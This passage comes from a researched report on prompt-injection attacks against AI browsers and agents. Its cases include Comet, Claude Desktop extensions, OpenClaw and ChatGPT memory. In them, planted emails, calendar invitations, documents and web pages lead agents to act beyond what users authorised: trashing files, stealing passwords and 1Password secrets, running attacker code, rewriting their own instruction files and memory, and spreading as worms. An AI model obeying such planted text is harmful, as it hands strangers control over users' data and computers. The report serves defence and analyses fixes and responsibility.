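The distinction is still useful to anyone building a filter. Hidden instructions often have features that software can look for, such as invisible text or orders addressed to an AI. A request for this week's customer list has none of these features, and a real colleague might send the same words. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described the same difficulty with claimed approvals.

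The best evidence against the supposed team leader was his outside Gmail address. Software can compare an address with the company directory without judging the wording of the email. That check would fail if the attacker had taken over the team leader's real account.

Varonis recommends human approval before an agent forwards login details or writes to someone for the first time. Either rule would have paused the theft of the keys, and the second would also have paused the theft of the customer list. The approval request would have to show the recipient's full address, since the name alone would look right. Neither rule would have stopped the agent from opening the gift card site, because both apply only to sending email.

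A similar request can delete data instead of stealing it. *From Inbox to Wipeout* (Rousseau, 2025) describes a test in which the AI browser Comet had access to a user's Gmail and Google Drive. The user asked it to check the mail and complete any recent organisation tasks. One email, written like a friendly note from a colleague, asked for tidying up, and Comet moved the user's files to the trash without asking for confirmation.

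This case is difficult for the model because the user had told it to do what emails asked, without saying whose emails to follow. Files in the trash can usually be restored, so a user who noticed in time might have lost very little. A confirmation step that listed the files would have given the user a chance to stop the deletion.

### Why a signed-in browser is so powerful

Comet used connectors to reach Gmail and Drive in Rousseau's test, but an AI browser can often reach such accounts without them. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request. The site accepts those requests without asking for the password again. An assistant built into the browser works inside the same session, so its clicks look like the user's to the website.

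A connector can limit an assistant to reading mail. But an assistant using a signed-in mail page can normally read, send and delete messages and change the account's settings, because the user can. The same applies to every other site where the user is signed in, such as a bank, a shop or an employer's payroll system. The user never sees these permissions listed in one place, and they grow with each new login.

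The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, keeps websites apart in an ordinary browser. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven AI browsers. In four of them, text planted on one page could make the assistant read data from other sites. A malicious page is then kept away from the user's mail only if the model resists the planted text.

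### PleaseFix

Zenity found that the same weakness could expose files on the user's computer and the contents of a password manager. It announced these attacks on 3 March 2026 as part of PleaseFix, its name for a family of vulnerabilities in AI browsers from several companies (Zenity, 2026). Both attacks it described in detail targeted Perplexity's Comet.

Each attack began with an ordinary-looking calendar invitation that had instructions far down in its description. Zenity calls the attacks zero-click, although the user had to ask Comet to accept or otherwise handle the invitation. Someone who ignored invitations from strangers would have been safe from this version, but many people would ask an assistant to handle an invitation to a plausible job interview.

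The first part of Zenity Labs' two-part *PerplexedBrowser* describes the theft of files. After the user asked Comet to accept a meeting, it visited the attacker's website, looked through folders on the computer, opened a file of dummy passwords and sent the contents out in a web address. It could do this in a side panel while the user was still looking at the calendar. In one version of the attack, Comet gave a warning only after it had sent the data, and in another it gave no warning.

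Zenity's attack on Comet used an ordinary browser feature rather than a conventional software flaw. Any browser can display files from the computer it runs on, which is normally safe because it does so only when the user asks. In Comet, the model could also open these files as part of a task, without the user asking for them.

The second attack used 1Password, which stores passwords in an encrypted vault. In September 2025, 1Password announced a partnership with Perplexity and an extension for Comet, promising that "credentials stay private, even when engaging with AI features". In the set-up that Zenity Labs tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. During that time, anyone using the browser, including Comet's assistant, could open 1Password's website and be signed in automatically.

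Comet opened an entry in the vault, displayed its password and sent it to the attacker. In a longer version of the attack, Comet also changed the account's main password and collected the Secret Key, a second code that 1Password requires when someone signs in on a new device. The attacker could then open the whole vault from another computer. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for further proof such as a code from a phone, would have prevented that login but not the theft of individual passwords, because the user's own browser was already signed in.

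The password attack combined several permissions that seem reasonable in a browser. The assistant could read a stranger's invitation, use a site where the user was signed in, change settings there and open any web address. 1Password's encryption did not prevent the attack because the vault was already unlocked.

### How Perplexity and 1Password responded

Perplexity classified the file attack as critical after Zenity reported it in October 2025. It changed Comet's code to block the assistant from opening local files, regardless of the model's output, while still letting the user open them. The first version of the block came in January 2026, and Zenity found a way around it within days. Zenity confirmed on 13 February that a second patch worked.

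An AI browser's assistant loses little if it can't open local files, but blocking it from every signed-in site would defeat much of the browser's purpose. Perplexity therefore responded to the password attack by improving its detection of planted instructions, making Comet ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, and letting users block the assistant from chosen sites. Blocking it from 1Password would have prevented the whole attack, but the user has to know about the danger and add each site by hand.

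1Password concluded in November 2025 that its product was not at fault. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, call the problem an "ecosystem-level risk" and write that the attack bypassed none of 1Password's controls. They point out that the extension fills in passwords only on matching websites, handles one item at a time and does nothing while locked. Even with these limits, a single password may be all an attacker wants, and an attacker who has taken over the account no longer needs the extension.

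1Password added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in to its website. Users can also make the extension ask before it fills in a password, using a pop-up that the assistant can't see. This is better than a confirmation the model has to start, because a planted instruction can't make the model skip it. According to Zenity Labs, having both settings on would have prevented the attack. When Zenity published its findings, users still had to change the defaults themselves.

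Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, said of PleaseFix: "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." He is right about the model's tendency to confuse a stranger's instructions with the user's, but the damage is easier to limit. Perplexity limited it by removing the assistant's access to local files.

A later 1Password product, made for Anthropic's Claude, hides login details from the model. According to 1Password, the user approves each sign-in request in its desktop app, which then fills in the details. This protects the password but doesn't limit what the assistant does on the site afterwards. Zenity presented PleaseFix at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, and Antipov describes hackers getting an AI to shop at someone else's expense. If the user is already signed in to a shop with a saved card, the assistant may be able to buy something without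 handling a password, and the last chance to stop the purchase is a confirmation step before payment.

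## From an email or calendar event to code on the user's computer

An attacker who plants an instruction can normally use only the tools the assistant has. Gemini could open a window in the user's home because Google had given it a tool for controlling smart-home devices. A tool that runs commands on the user's computer removes that limit, because the attacker can then run any program the user could.

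Some assistants offer a second route. They load add-ons from a folder at startup, so anything that can write to the folder can get code to run. A stranger can use either route only if it is available in the session that reads the stranger's text, where a session is one run of the model with its own input and tools. OpenClaw had a command tool in the session that read Imperva's contact card, so a contact's name was enough to make it download and run a script. In ReLeak, Copilot's code interpreter also ran code for an attacker, but on Microsoft's servers rather than the worker's laptop.

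### A calendar event in Claude Desktop

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, lets users add desktop extensions. Each extension is an MCP server (a program that offers tools to the model) in a single file that installs with one click. Unlike Chrome extensions, desktop extensions do not run in a sandbox that keeps them away from the operating system. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, by the browser security firm LayerX, reports that an extension can read any file, run commands, use stored login details and change system settings. LayerX calls this "full system privileges". Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* describes it more exactly as the privileges of the user's own account, which on most people's computers covers nearly everything they care about.

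In a test LayerX reported on 9 February 2026, Claude had access to Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, a separately installed extension that runs commands on the local machine. The user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained plain-language instructions to download some code and run it. Claude did so without asking, which would have let a real attacker take over the computer.

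LayerX did not try to hide or disguise the instructions. It argues that a human assistant would have understood the request to be about scheduling conflicts, whereas Claude took it as permission to carry out whatever the event described. This is right about most calendars, but people also put their own chores in them, and a user with an event called "renew the car insurance" might want Claude to do it. To tell a user's own chores from an attacker's instructions, Claude would need to know who wrote the event. LayerX doesn't say which account created the event in its test. A stranger could have sent it as an invitation, as in the attacks on Gemini.

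The attack is zero-click in the usual sense because the victim never has to open the event. But it depended on an unusually open-ended request, and LayerX reports no results for narrower requests, such as asking what is on the calendar today. LayerX says the attack works reliably but doesn't give the number of attempts or the version of Claude.

LayerX cites more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, but the number of users open to this particular attack may have been much smaller. Geordie AI points out that Claude Desktop can't run code as first installed, and that the user must have enabled both the calendar and the command tool. LayerX doesn't say how many users had both.

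### The dispute over responsibility

Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. Anthropic declined to fix it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes the company as saying that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the set of attacks the product is supposed to withstand. The company describes local MCP servers as a development tool that works inside the user's own environment. Users choose which servers to install, and the servers can reach whatever the user's permissions allow.

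Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez pointed out in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) that the attack works only on someone who has deliberately installed these tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". She advised the same caution as with any other third-party software, and said that Anthropic, like the rest of the industry, was working to address prompt injection.

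Much of the disagreement is about that permission. LayerX stresses that no confirmation appeared, and its report doesn't mention a setting that controls this. If Anthropic is right, the user had switched confirmation off earlier. Someone who had left it on would have asked about their calendar and then seen a request to run a command, which many people would have found suspicious enough to refuse. In that case, LayerX found a dangerous combination of settings, which is still worth publishing but is hard to describe as a flaw in every installation.

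Anthropic's position has its own weakness. A user who lets a command tool run without prompts probably does so for a particular kind of work, such as programming, where approving every step is tedious. But the permission covers every use of the tool, including when Claude has just read a stranger's invitation. The comparison with third-party software is also weak. The calendar connector only read events and Desktop Commander only ran the commands it received, so a careful user could have checked both extensions and missed the danger, which came from making both available to one model.

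The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* reports that, according to LayerX, Anthropic said Claude's behaviour fits a design that favours autonomy and lets extensions work together. In its own published statements, Anthropic instead points to the user's choices. Udo Schneider of the security firm Trend Micro told The Decoder that security and usefulness compete directly in such agents. Schneider considers the risk acceptable if people take it knowingly, but believes many do not.

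The outside experts CSO Online interviewed disagreed about who should have prevented the attack. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, said that agents are meant to chain actions together, so companies should control which extensions their staff install, though he also wanted Anthropic to improve its permission boundaries. Steven Eric Fisher, a former director of cybersecurity at Walmart, said the problem was the lack of a common standard for specifying what an AI may access. Without one, Fisher said, Anthropic could only patch individual cases, and a company's security staff could do little more than try to contain the problem.

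Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC rejected the idea that autonomous agents have to be like this. He saw a young software company extending its product into an area it didn't understand. Rock Lambros of the security firm RockCyber objected more specifically that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, its programming agent, but then shipped desktop extensions without one. His objection is hard to answer, because a sandbox limits the damage while still letting Claude combine tools. It would restrict tools like Desktop Commander, which people install to work across their whole computer, but Anthropic could at least have turned it on by default.

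LayerX argued that Anthropic's design was worse than its competitors'. Paz had also tested Comet, Atlas and Copilot, and said they ask for permission before going beyond what the user requested. His colleague Eyal Arazi said that compromising an AI browser doesn't give access to the computer's files. Both claims overstate the browsers' safety. Comet had moved a user's Drive files to the trash without asking, and in Zenity's calendar attack it opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents out. Perplexity's successful second patch for that attack was not confirmed until four days after LayerX's report. Arazi's comparison holds for running programs, which gives an attacker more power than opening files.

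Anthropic has accepted reports about faults in its own extensions. In July 2025, Koi Security reported flaws in three of them, the connectors for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*. The flaws were confirmed through Anthropic's reporting programme as high severity, with a score of 8.9. The company seems to distinguish between a faulty extension and a sound one that Claude uses on a stranger's instructions.

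A similar dispute arose over MCP itself. OX Security reported that the protocol's design lets attackers run code on systems with vulnerable implementations, and estimated that there are up to 200,000 such servers. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

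The distinction makes sense for deciding which engineers should fix what, but it leaves only the user responsible for a harmful combination of tools, and the user is least able to foresee it. Paz called for a "shared responsibility" model that defines who must secure each layer. Under such a model, Anthropic could reasonably leave the choice of extensions to the user and still be responsible for how Claude passes text between them.

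### What Anthropic offers now

In early December 2026, Anthropic's help page for desktop extensions still did not describe a sandbox for them. It points users to a directory of extensions that Anthropic has reviewed, though they can also install others from a file. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can turn off public extensions or limit staff to an approved list. A company can also override the app's settings by enforcing its own policy on each computer.

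Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks* describes a finer control for companies that deploy Claude Desktop through third-party providers. For each tool on a server that the company supplies, administrators can allow it, block it or make Claude ask first. Locking a command tool to "ask" would address the main point in Anthropic's defence, because employees could no longer choose to run the tool without prompts.

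These controls give less protection to someone using Claude Desktop at home, who has no administrator. Reviewing extensions individually would not catch LayerX's attack, because both extensions worked as intended. Anthropic doesn't say when it introduced the controls, and some may be older than LayerX's report. Anthropic's newer models follow fewer planted instructions than those available in February, so the same calendar event might well fail today, but a model that did follow the planted instruction would have the same access to the computer.

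### OpenClaw's mail hook

LayerX's attack needed the user to ask Claude something. In February, *BrokenClaw Part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet (2026), reported an attack that needed no request from the user. An email to an OpenClaw user gave the sender control of the user's computer. The attack also needed no click, unlike CVE-2026-25253, an OpenClaw flaw that required one. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a malicious website using that flaw to steal the user's access token.

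The researcher installed OpenClaw with its standard configuration on a fresh Linux machine and added the hook for Gmail. Five settings mattered.

| Setting | As it stood in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Every new email started a run of the agent |
| Role of the email's text | OpenClaw gave it to the model as a user message, with a security warning around it |
| Tools | The run could use any tool the agent had |
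| Sandbox | Off unless the user turned it on, so commands had the user's own permissions |
| Add-ons | At each restart, OpenClaw loaded plugins from a folder in the agent's workspace without checking a signature |

Software labels each message to a model with a role, and companies train models to give the most authority to the system's rules, then to the user, and less to tool results. An email that an agent looks up normally arrives as a tool result, but the mail hook's role setting labeled emails as user messages. A stranger's words therefore had the same label as the owner's, which conflicted with the warning not to trust them.

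OpenClaw's developers treated a similar arrangement elsewhere in the program as a security flaw. According to an advisory listed by GitLab, OpenClaw had stored messages sent from one agent session to another under the user's role without recording their source. A model could therefore treat them as direct orders from the user.

The researcher did not call the mail hook's behaviour a bug, writing that the software "behaves as expected, designed and documented". OpenClaw's documentation describes the sandbox as optional, its installer warns the user, and its security policy puts prompt injection out of scope. This defence resembles Anthropic's, but the OpenClaw user had done much less to create the danger. According to Anthropic, LayerX's victim had installed a command tool and switched off its prompts. The OpenClaw user had only followed the instructions for connecting Gmail and left the program's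 defaults in place.

A warning at installation is fair to experimenters, and veganmosfet calls OpenClaw a "playground project". But more than 200,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of its relaunch under that name in January 2026, and many of them will not have read the security documentation as closely as veganmosfet did.

According to the researcher, the two models in the test, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, detected planted instructions very reliably and refused to run code that looked malicious. Both still eventually carried out the attack. In Anthropic's tests of the same Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts had failed in a restricted coding environment. The two results are compatible because the researcher tailored each email by hand to the model that would read it and didn't report how many attempts failed. They show that a zero success rate in one setting is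 weak evidence of safety in another, especially when a single success gives the attacker control of the whole machine.

### Repairs, and later tests with newer models

The researcher emailed OpenClaw's creator on 6 February and proposed turning off outside plugins by default and delivering emails as tool results. The researcher advised users to run mail sessions in a sandbox with few tools.

OpenClaw closed the plugin route in version 2026.3.12, released in March. According to GitHub's *GHSA-99QW-6MR3-36QR* (2026), the program now loads plugins from a workspace only after the user has marked it as trusted. The advisory describes a different attack, in which the user downloads someone else's project and starts OpenClaw inside it. Both attacks use the same folder, so the fix should also block one in which an email leads the agent to put a file there. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32920* (2026) covers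 the same flaw.

The other two protections were weaker than the researcher had hoped. The second and third parts of the BrokenClaw series report an escape from the sandbox that had contained the mail session, and code execution from an email that arrived as a tool result. Giving the email a less authoritative role is still sensible because it removes a false signal, but it helps only if the model gives instructions in that role less weight. The sandbox's protection is limited by what it lets the session access.

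Later instalments tested newer models and got the same result. *BrokenClaw Part 6* (veganmosfet, May 2026) reported that both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ran untrusted code after reading a web page, and that GPT-5.5 also did so after summarising an email. *BrokenClaw Part 7* (veganmosfet, June 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 "reliably" gave an attacker control when the user asked for a summary of an email. Both tests used versions of OpenClaw released after the plugin repair. Closing the folder was therefore not enough while the session that read outside text could still run commands.

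The series has three limitations. In the May and June tests, the user asked for the summary or the web page, so neither test repeated the fully automatic attack of February. One skilled person prepared all the attacks, adapted them to each model, and did not say how many attempts failed. The latest Opus model tested was 4.8, and Anthropic reports that Opus 5 and 5.5 resist planted instructions better.

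In ShiftMag's *I Tried to Get OpenClaw to Betray Me*, a developer made a less determined attempt to turn an OpenClaw agent against its owner, and the model caught it the first time. That is probably the more typical result, but it doesn't make a user safe from a skilled attacker who targets them. The article also notes that the Gmail permissions requested by the agent's Google add-on apply to every email in the account, so a user can't let the agent read newsletters while keeping it away from password resets.

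### Two official records

According to Anthropic, the user in LayerX's test had switched off the permission prompts. AgenticMail, a set of programs that gives AI agents real email addresses and phone numbers, switched them off in its own code. The agents it works with include Claude Code, which can run commands on the user's computer.

NVD's *CVE-2026-57495 Detail*, published in July 2026, describes how AgenticMail handled outside emails sent to the inbox that linked it to Claude Code. AgenticMail resumed the operator's Claude Code session with permission checks off and copied the email's sender, subject and preview into the prompt. The agent that read this text could run commands, change files and fetch web pages under the operator's identity, without anyone's approval.

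The part of AgenticMail that could start a session with full powers did not check that the sender was the operator. The developers had evidently seen the danger elsewhere, because the part that handled emailed replies to the agent's questions did make this check and rejected messages from anyone else. They fixed the flaw in all four affected packages. GitLab's *GHSA-fq4x-789w-jg5h* (2026), dated 18 June, scores it 5.9 out of 10 under an older version of CVSS, and NVD's record shows 8.2 under a newer one.

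Neither record reports a demonstration, so nobody has shown how often Claude Code would have obeyed such an email. The design was still dangerous, because the model's judgement was the only protection against a stranger using the command tool. Checking the sender is a large improvement, but anyone can forge an email's "From" address, so the check works only if the mail system rejects forgeries.

The other record concerns CVE-2026-24764, the OpenClaw flaw that put Slack channel descriptions into the system prompt. GitHub's *GHSA-782P-5FR5-7FJ8* (2026) calls it remote code execution in the title, but its text claims less. It says that the flaw affects only people who use the Slack integration, and that a successful attack could cause unintended tool use or expose data if tools are switched on. OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) gives the flaw a low severity score of 3.7.

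The title is accurate for an installation where the agent can run commands without approval and the model follows instructions planted in the description. If the agent can only search messages, the same instructions could do far less. For a user deciding how urgently to update, the agent's list of tools is therefore a better guide than the title or the score.

### A study of 470 advisories

OpenClaw's developers and outside researchers have documented an unusually large number of its flaws. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 security advisories, which are notices that describe a flaw and the versions it affects. The advisories were filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, and a February snapshot had 190.

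The study classifies flaws by which of ten places in the system an attacker can reach them from, and by which of six stages of an attack they belong to: getting content in, manipulating what the model reads, making the agent act, obtaining login details, gaining further privileges, and doing the final harm. Five of the stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers added the manipulation stage because ordinary intrusions have no equivalent. At that stage the attacker has not run any code or broken any rule, and the tool request that later reaches the software enforcing the rules looks legitimate.

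| Place in the system | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, the central program that connects all the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to chat services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules deciding which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Link between the model's decisions and its tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Distribution of plugins and skills (add-on instructions) | 28 | 6.0% |
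| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| The computer's operating system | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model's provider | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | 1 | 0.2% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high. The main finding, however, is that OpenClaw had no central check on whom and what to trust. Each part had its own check, often slightly different from the others, so fixing one did not fix the rest.

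The clearest examples are in the chat connections, where thirteen advisories concern code that matched users to the allowlist by a name that could change. Telegram, for example, gives each account a permanent number, but OpenClaw also accepted the username, which its owner can give up and someone else can then claim. The developers had treated matching by username as a feature, and their own tests confirmed that it worked. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws. The repairs they examined mostly removed code.

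The 77 flaws in the command rules arose from a different assumption, that OpenClaw could judge whether a command was allowed by examining its text. People can write the same command in many ways, and researchers kept finding versions that the rules failed to recognise. OpenClaw also left enforcement of the sandbox's isolation to the settings of separate container software, so two users who had both switched the sandbox on could have very different protection.

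The study also found that an attacker could combine three gateway and command-running flaws to gain remote code execution. None was rated critical, so fixing only critical flaws would have left all three open. The study also describes a malicious skill that posed as a finance tool and led users to install malware themselves, so OpenClaw's command rules could not stop it.

The count of only 11 advisories for text that the model reads is misleadingly low, because OpenClaw's security policy excludes prompt injection. An email that causes the model to misuse a tool may therefore never become an advisory. All the advisory counts depend on where researchers looked and what the project agreed to record, so they are a poor guide to which route an attacker would choose.

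Some of the detailed analysis is also still based on the February snapshot. For example, the section on chat services discusses 35 advisories, although the full set has 119. The repeated mistakes are well documented in the changes to OpenClaw's code, but the study doesn't show whether the later advisories have the same causes in the same proportions.

The researchers say that traditional rules alone can't deal with a manipulated model, because they don't show who prompted a request. That is true of rules that try to judge each command. But a rule that gives the mail-reading session no command tool doesn't depend on that information, provided that no other session will run commands on its behalf.

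## Changes that stay after the message is gone

A planted email can also affect sessions that never read it. Assistants keep some text between sessions, such as facts about the user, standing instructions, scheduled tasks and a list of the accounts they accept instructions from. The software later puts this text back into the model's input, often with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it. An attacker who gets one item stored doesn't need the model to obey a second email, and deleting the original email doesn't remove the stored item.

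### OpenClaw's standing instructions

OpenClaw keeps its standing instructions in plain text files that the agent can edit. SOUL.md describes the agent's character and limits, AGENTS.md its working procedures, and HEARTBEAT.md its recurring jobs. OpenClaw copies all three into the system prompt, where they carry more authority than an email.

Zenity's *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, from February 2026, describes an employee who has linked OpenClaw to the company's Slack and Google accounts. During an ordinary task, OpenClaw read a document that began like routine business text but had instructions further down. It then added the attacker's Telegram bot as a new chat connection. From then on, it followed commands from the bot as it would from its owner, and Zenity used it to copy files out and delete them.

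Zenity also used the bot to make two longer-lasting changes. The agent rewrote SOUL.md to make itself fetch further instructions from an outside server, and it created a scheduled task in Windows that repeated this edit every two minutes. Removing the Telegram connection would no longer have helped, and Windows would soon have overwritten any correction to SOUL.md. Zenity then had the agent install an ordinary remote-control program, which gives an attacker access without OpenClaw.

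Zenity withheld the planted text and gave no success rate. The attack used no software flaw, since OpenClaw is designed to be able to add connections and edit its own files. The new connection would have been the easiest change to prevent. People rarely add one, so requiring a confirmation that the model can't give would be little trouble for the owner.

*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, by McCauley, Schulz and colleagues at the security firm HiddenLayer (2026), describes an attack that changed a different file, HEARTBEAT.md. When a user asked the agent to summarise a web page, the agent ran a script from the researchers' server without asking for approval, and the script added instructions to the file. By default, OpenClaw carries out the jobs in HEARTBEAT.md every 30 minutes, so the agent kept returning to the server for new instructions. In another test, a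 planted instruction changed the agent's memory file and made it write only in capital letters in every later chat, though a real attacker would presumably choose a less noticeable change.

McCauley and colleagues recommend a principle from conventional computer security, that a system should not be able to modify the instructions it is executing. For OpenClaw, this would mean the agent can't change its standing instructions unless the user approves. The protection would have to cover the command tool as well as the file editor, because HiddenLayer's script wrote to the file directly, with the user's permissions.

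An attacker may not need a script. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) found that misinformation the agent read during a scheduled background check could pass into its long-term memory through ordinary saving and then influence a new session. The user might never see the original text.

### ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT's memory feature stores facts about the user and applies them in later chats. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* describes an early attack on this feature, in which a researcher made the ChatGPT app for Mac send a copy of every later exchange to his server. The victim only had to ask ChatGPT to look at a web link.

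By September 2025, when Radware reported ZombieAgent, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that had already used a connector, which should have kept emails from changing the memory. But according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a file that the user shared with ChatGPT could still change the memory, and ChatGPT could still use a connector after reading its memory.

Radware's file stored two rules. One made ChatGPT check an email from the attacker for further orders before answering any message, and the other made it save any sensitive information the user mentioned. Both applied in every new chat. Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

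The memory attack was one-click because the user had to share the file once. The "zero-click" label in Radware's publicity fits a separate part of ZombieAgent, which stole data by email, much as ShadowLeak had.

OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, almost 12 weeks after Radware reported it. Radware doesn't describe the fix or say whether OpenAI removed rules already in users' memories. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a safeguard on outgoing data. ChatGPT automatically opens only exact web addresses that an independent index has already found on the public web. For any other address, it looks for a different site or warns the user before opening it. This makes it harder to use a planted memory to send data out, but it wouldn't remove a false medical history from memory.

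### How often a planted memory matters

A planted memory can do harm only if the assistant saves it and later uses it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured both steps on OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source agent, with 3,240 test cases. The last column below combines the two rates for each type of attack and averages the results.

| Agent | Saved the planted text | Used it later, if saved | Did both |
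|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | About 5% |
| Hermes | 67% | 65% | About 43% |

Hermes saves to memory more freely than OpenClaw and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. The features that help an agent remember its user therefore also help an attacker. Both agents ran on only one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the comparison between them is more informative than the rates themselves.

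Some of the planted texts contained no instruction. An agent with a rule to save useful information may save a false address for the office Wi-Fi login page because it looks useful. The best of four prompt injection filters caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as an order to remember something, but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary information.

Models differ widely in what they save. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted false memories in documents such as news articles and legal filings. When the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, GPT-5.5 saved it in 99.8% of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64%. When it was meant to change the assistant's later actions, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

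The false memories mostly had an effect when the user raised the same subject again. Across six models, the whole attack then worked in 41% to 74% of tests on the assistant's replies and in 3% to 66% of tests on its actions. It almost never worked with unrelated requests. A false memory about a supplier might therefore have no effect for months, until the user asks which supplier to choose. By then, the user has probably forgotten the document it came from.

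Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products but doesn't give a typical success rate.

Written warnings against saving text from outside documents gave uneven protection. The best warning cut the rate for replies to 6% on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, but the rate rose to 65% when the researchers adapted the attack to the warning. The rate stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

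### Spread from one assistant to the next

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In 2024, researchers showed with Morris II, named after a 1988 worm, that a piece of text could spread between email assistants in a similar way. One assistant read the text and copied it into an email it was writing. The recipient's assistant stored that email, retrieved it later and copied the text again.

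The Morris II experiments used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In one set-up, about one in five emails written by an infected assistant compromised another assistant. In a chain of 20 assistants, the malicious text kept copying itself and doing its harm almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are old, and the mail system was a closed simulation.

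ZombieAgent instead spread through the attacker's server. ChatGPT sent the server addresses from the victim's inbox, and the server mailed the same attack to those people. Shutting down the server would have stopped the spread, but it wouldn't stop a text that assistants copy themselves.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on a closed network of OpenClaw agents. A trial counted as a success only if an agent saved the worm's text in AGENTS.md, carried out its instructions after a restart and passed it on. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% to 84% across the five models. The worm spread best when an infected agent recommended a malicious add-on to another agent, which worked in 82% of trials. It travelled through as many as five agents in a row. In a separate test, the altered file was still there after five restarts on all 90 infected agents.

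The researchers then tried OpenClaw's own protections on four of the models. Restricting which commands could run stopped all the harmful ones, but 75% of the agents still saved the text and 70% passed it on. An owner who saw the blocked commands might think the attack had failed. The sandbox stopped the worm because it discarded the agent's changes to files when the session ended. This only works if the attack can't escape the sandbox, and veganmosfet had reported a way to escape one. Written warnings in the agent's instructions only reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%.

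The sandbox was off in each of 50 OpenClaw configurations that users had backed up or deployed publicly on GitHub. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but the sandbox is off by default, so the result isn't surprising.

To estimate how far the worm could spread, Zhang and colleagues multiplied each agent's contacts per round by the success rate. With five contacts and a rate of 63%, each infected agent infects about three more per round, and the outbreak grows as long as new infections outpace cleaning. They project that at least 95% of 40,000 agents would be infected if owners cleaned only 5% of infected agents per round. But they assume that each agent has five contacts per round and that all five are vulnerable agents. If only one contact in ten were vulnerable, each infected agent would infect about 0.3 others per round. The worm would then spread more slowly with 5%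 cleaning, and would die out if owners cleaned half of the infected agents per round. The researchers expect slower spread in practice, partly because people in a chat may notice something odd.

A second 2026 study, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, also reports a worm spreading between different agent programs through files that the agents reread. None of these studies observed a worm spreading among people's real assistants. Radware (2026) wrote in its announcement of ZombieAgent that a single email "could" start a worm-like campaign. Its vice president Pascal Geenens said that attackers were already exploiting the blind spot around AI agents, but Radware gave no example, and the legal notice below the announcement lists his remark as a forward-looking statement. Zenity does report real attacks by one agent on another on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but such an attack becomes a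 worm only if the victim passes it on.

### Undoing the change

To recover, the user has to find out what the assistant changed and restore it. The order matters because a task or connection that is still active can undo the repair, as Zenity's scheduled task shows. The user should first stop the agent, then remove unfamiliar scheduled tasks and connections, and only then restore the instruction files and memory.

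| What the attack changed | Effect | Protection or repair |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's chat connections (Zenity) | The attacker could give the agent orders | Owner confirms each new connection; remove unknown ones |
| Windows scheduled tasks (Zenity) | Windows kept rewriting SOUL.md | Delete the task before restoring the file |
| SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and AGENTS.md (Zenity, HiddenLayer, AgentWorm) | The planted orders returned in later sessions | Owner approves edits; restore a clean copy |
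| ChatGPT's memory (Radware) | Hidden rules ran in every chat; medical advice was wrong | Review and delete entries |

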